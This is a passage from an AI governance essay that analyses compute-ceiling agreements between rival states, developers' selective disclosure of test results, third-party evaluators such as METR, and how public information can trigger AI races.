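A study that narrowed the range from five orders of magnitude to three would leave both states with a reason to cheat, but a further study that narrowed it to two would remove that reason. If the states would otherwise race to the top of the range, where catastrophe is certain, the second study would save each about 100 units and the first would save nothing.

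The first study would be useful if the agreement also punished cheating. With a range of five, the expected loss from cheating is 20 units per order of magnitude, so a penalty would have to add another 20 to deter it. With a range of three, a penalty of 7 would be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement for climate treaties and cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade.

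Penalties matter even more if the range has no sharp edge. Barrett finds that cooperation normally collapses under uncertainty, whether the tails of the distribution are thin or fat. In the compute example, suppose beliefs follow a bell curve with a width of only 0.5 orders of magnitude, and the ceiling carries a 1% risk. A state that went slightly past the ceiling would gain at a rate of 40 units per order of magnitude, while its expected loss would rise at a rate of only about 5. The two rates would be equal only where the risk had reached 12%. Fear of catastrophe alone would protect the 1% ceiling only if the width were below 0.07, which means knowing the danger point to within about 17%. No research method described so far comes close to that precision, so a cautious ceiling would need inspections and penalties however good the evidence became.

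### How AI differs from climate change

Emission cuts add up across countries, but a single training run could cause a catastrophe. One state's cheating is therefore enough to defeat an agreement on training, and a state that suspects its rival has already cheated has less reason to hold back. But few states could carry out the largest runs, so there are fewer to monitor than under a climate agreement.

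AI also promises an advantage over rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each state's best choice, arguing that states may overestimate the benefits and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too. In the example, if leaders valued cheating at 20 units per order of magnitude instead of 40, the dividing line would move from 2.5 orders of magnitude to 5. Research on the value of a lead could therefore help an agreement as much as research on danger-onset compute.

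The students all knew that a threshold existed and had the same information about it, but governments may deny that there is a danger point. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, ran a version of the game with no threshold. Groups in that version gave 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200. An uncertain threshold therefore led to more cooperation than no threshold, but not enough to prevent the loss.

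In the compute example, a state that saw only a 20% chance of any danger within reach would expect to lose 20 units instead of 100. Its dividing line would be half an order of magnitude. Each state has to be on the right side of its own line, so the more sceptical state determines how good the evidence has to be. An excellent American study would not make the agreement more stable if China didn't believe it.

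### Evidence from developers

The companies that train the largest models have the best data on them, and most would gain from a higher ceiling. The leading company might prefer a low ceiling that stopped others from catching up, since MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use. Either motive gives a company a reason to publish its results selectively.

Even a true result can mislead if the developer has selected it. In the earlier choice between two ceilings, a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity was worth 3.55. Suppose the developer runs the test twice, with independent errors, and publishes only one clean result if it gets any. A dangerous model would pass at least one run 19% of the time, so the real sensitivity is 81%, which is below the 83% the regime needs, and the published result is worth nothing. If the regime saw both results, they would be worth 7.2. Blackwell's theorem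 implies that selected results can never be worth more than the full record.

A regime that knows about a test can treat silence as evidence of danger, but that evidence is weaker when developers also have good reasons for secrecy. Suppose the developer runs the test once, hides any alarm, and must withhold half of its clean results for security reasons. When the regime hears nothing, the chance of danger is 8%, compared with 32% after a published alarm. The value of the test also falls by half, because the regime never sees half of the clean results that would have justified a higher ceiling.

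Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it said was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

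Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Yet regulators need that compute and training information to turn a test result into a compute figure. Anthropic's answer is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish their conclusions.

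For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can tell that a lot is missing, but they can't check how METR interpreted it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement. A rival government would have even more reason to object, since it would have to trust an American nonprofit's account of an American company's secrets.

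### Results that are dangerous to share

Publishing everything would create other problems. If a detailed report shows that a model can help with a step in making a weapon, attackers can learn from it which model to use and what to ask. Details of how a developer got a capability from less compute could help its competitors do the same.

A more precise estimate of danger-onset compute is hazardous too, because it makes a secret project easier to plan as well as making a ceiling easier to set. By the earlier figures, sixteen H100 chips can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If a study showed that a capability useful to an army began at 10^25 FLOP, a government would know that about 320 such chips could produce it in a year. Without the study, the government might not try, because it couldn't tell whether it needed hundreds of chips or hundreds of thousands.

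Inspectors could reduce this risk by publishing the recommended ceiling and how confident they are in it, while keeping the tasks, the methods and the model's answers secret. Other governments would then need some other reason to trust the result.

### Tests that both sides can trust

Rival companies have already let the same outsider examine them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. All four companies are American, so the exercise shows less about what rival states would accept.

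Outside reviewers can also change what a company says. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February risk report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR had seen unpublished material and judged that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, but expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

An agreement between states could go further. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would already have to approve the larger permitted runs. They could also register each test in advance and watch every attempt, so that a developer couldn't keep rerunning a test until the model passed.

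However, each side should probably design its own test instead of designing one jointly. In the earlier example, a test with 80% sensitivity was worth nothing alone, but two such tests with independent errors were worth 5.7. Tests designed separately would be less likely to share a blind spot, and if a model had to pass both, neither side would have to rely on the other's test. The disadvantage is that each state would let its rival's experts examine its best models, and those experts might learn how to build such models.

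### When public information harms everyone

Good's proof that free evidence can't hurt applies to a single decision-maker, whose information doesn't change what anyone else does. The result can fail between rivals. Suppose two evenly matched states are considering a race to build advanced AI. The winner would gain 100 units and the loser would lose 100. The risk of catastrophe would lower each state's expected payoff by 30. If they agree not to race, both get 0. As long as neither knows who would win, racing is worth −30 to each, so both prefer the agreement.

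If a public test showed which state would win, that state would expect 100 − 30 = 70 from racing and would leave the agreement. The other would end up with −130. The average is −30, so before the test, each state would be better off without it. A test that picked the winner only 70% of the time would have the same effect, because the apparent leader would still expect to gain 10 from racing.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of an AI race in which teams can give up safety to get ahead. The model compares teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing more could make a disaster more likely, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to take risks.

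In these examples, the harm comes from learning who is ahead rather than where danger begins. A regime could try to publish only evidence about where danger begins, but the two are hard to separate. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up helps governments judge how soon a ceiling would have to fall, but China can also use it to judge how fast an American company is moving. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that racing makes signs of danger harder to notice, so if such a disclosure set off a race, governments might also learn less afterwards. Inspectors could leave out the names of companies and models, but with so few developers at the frontier, rivals could often guess them.
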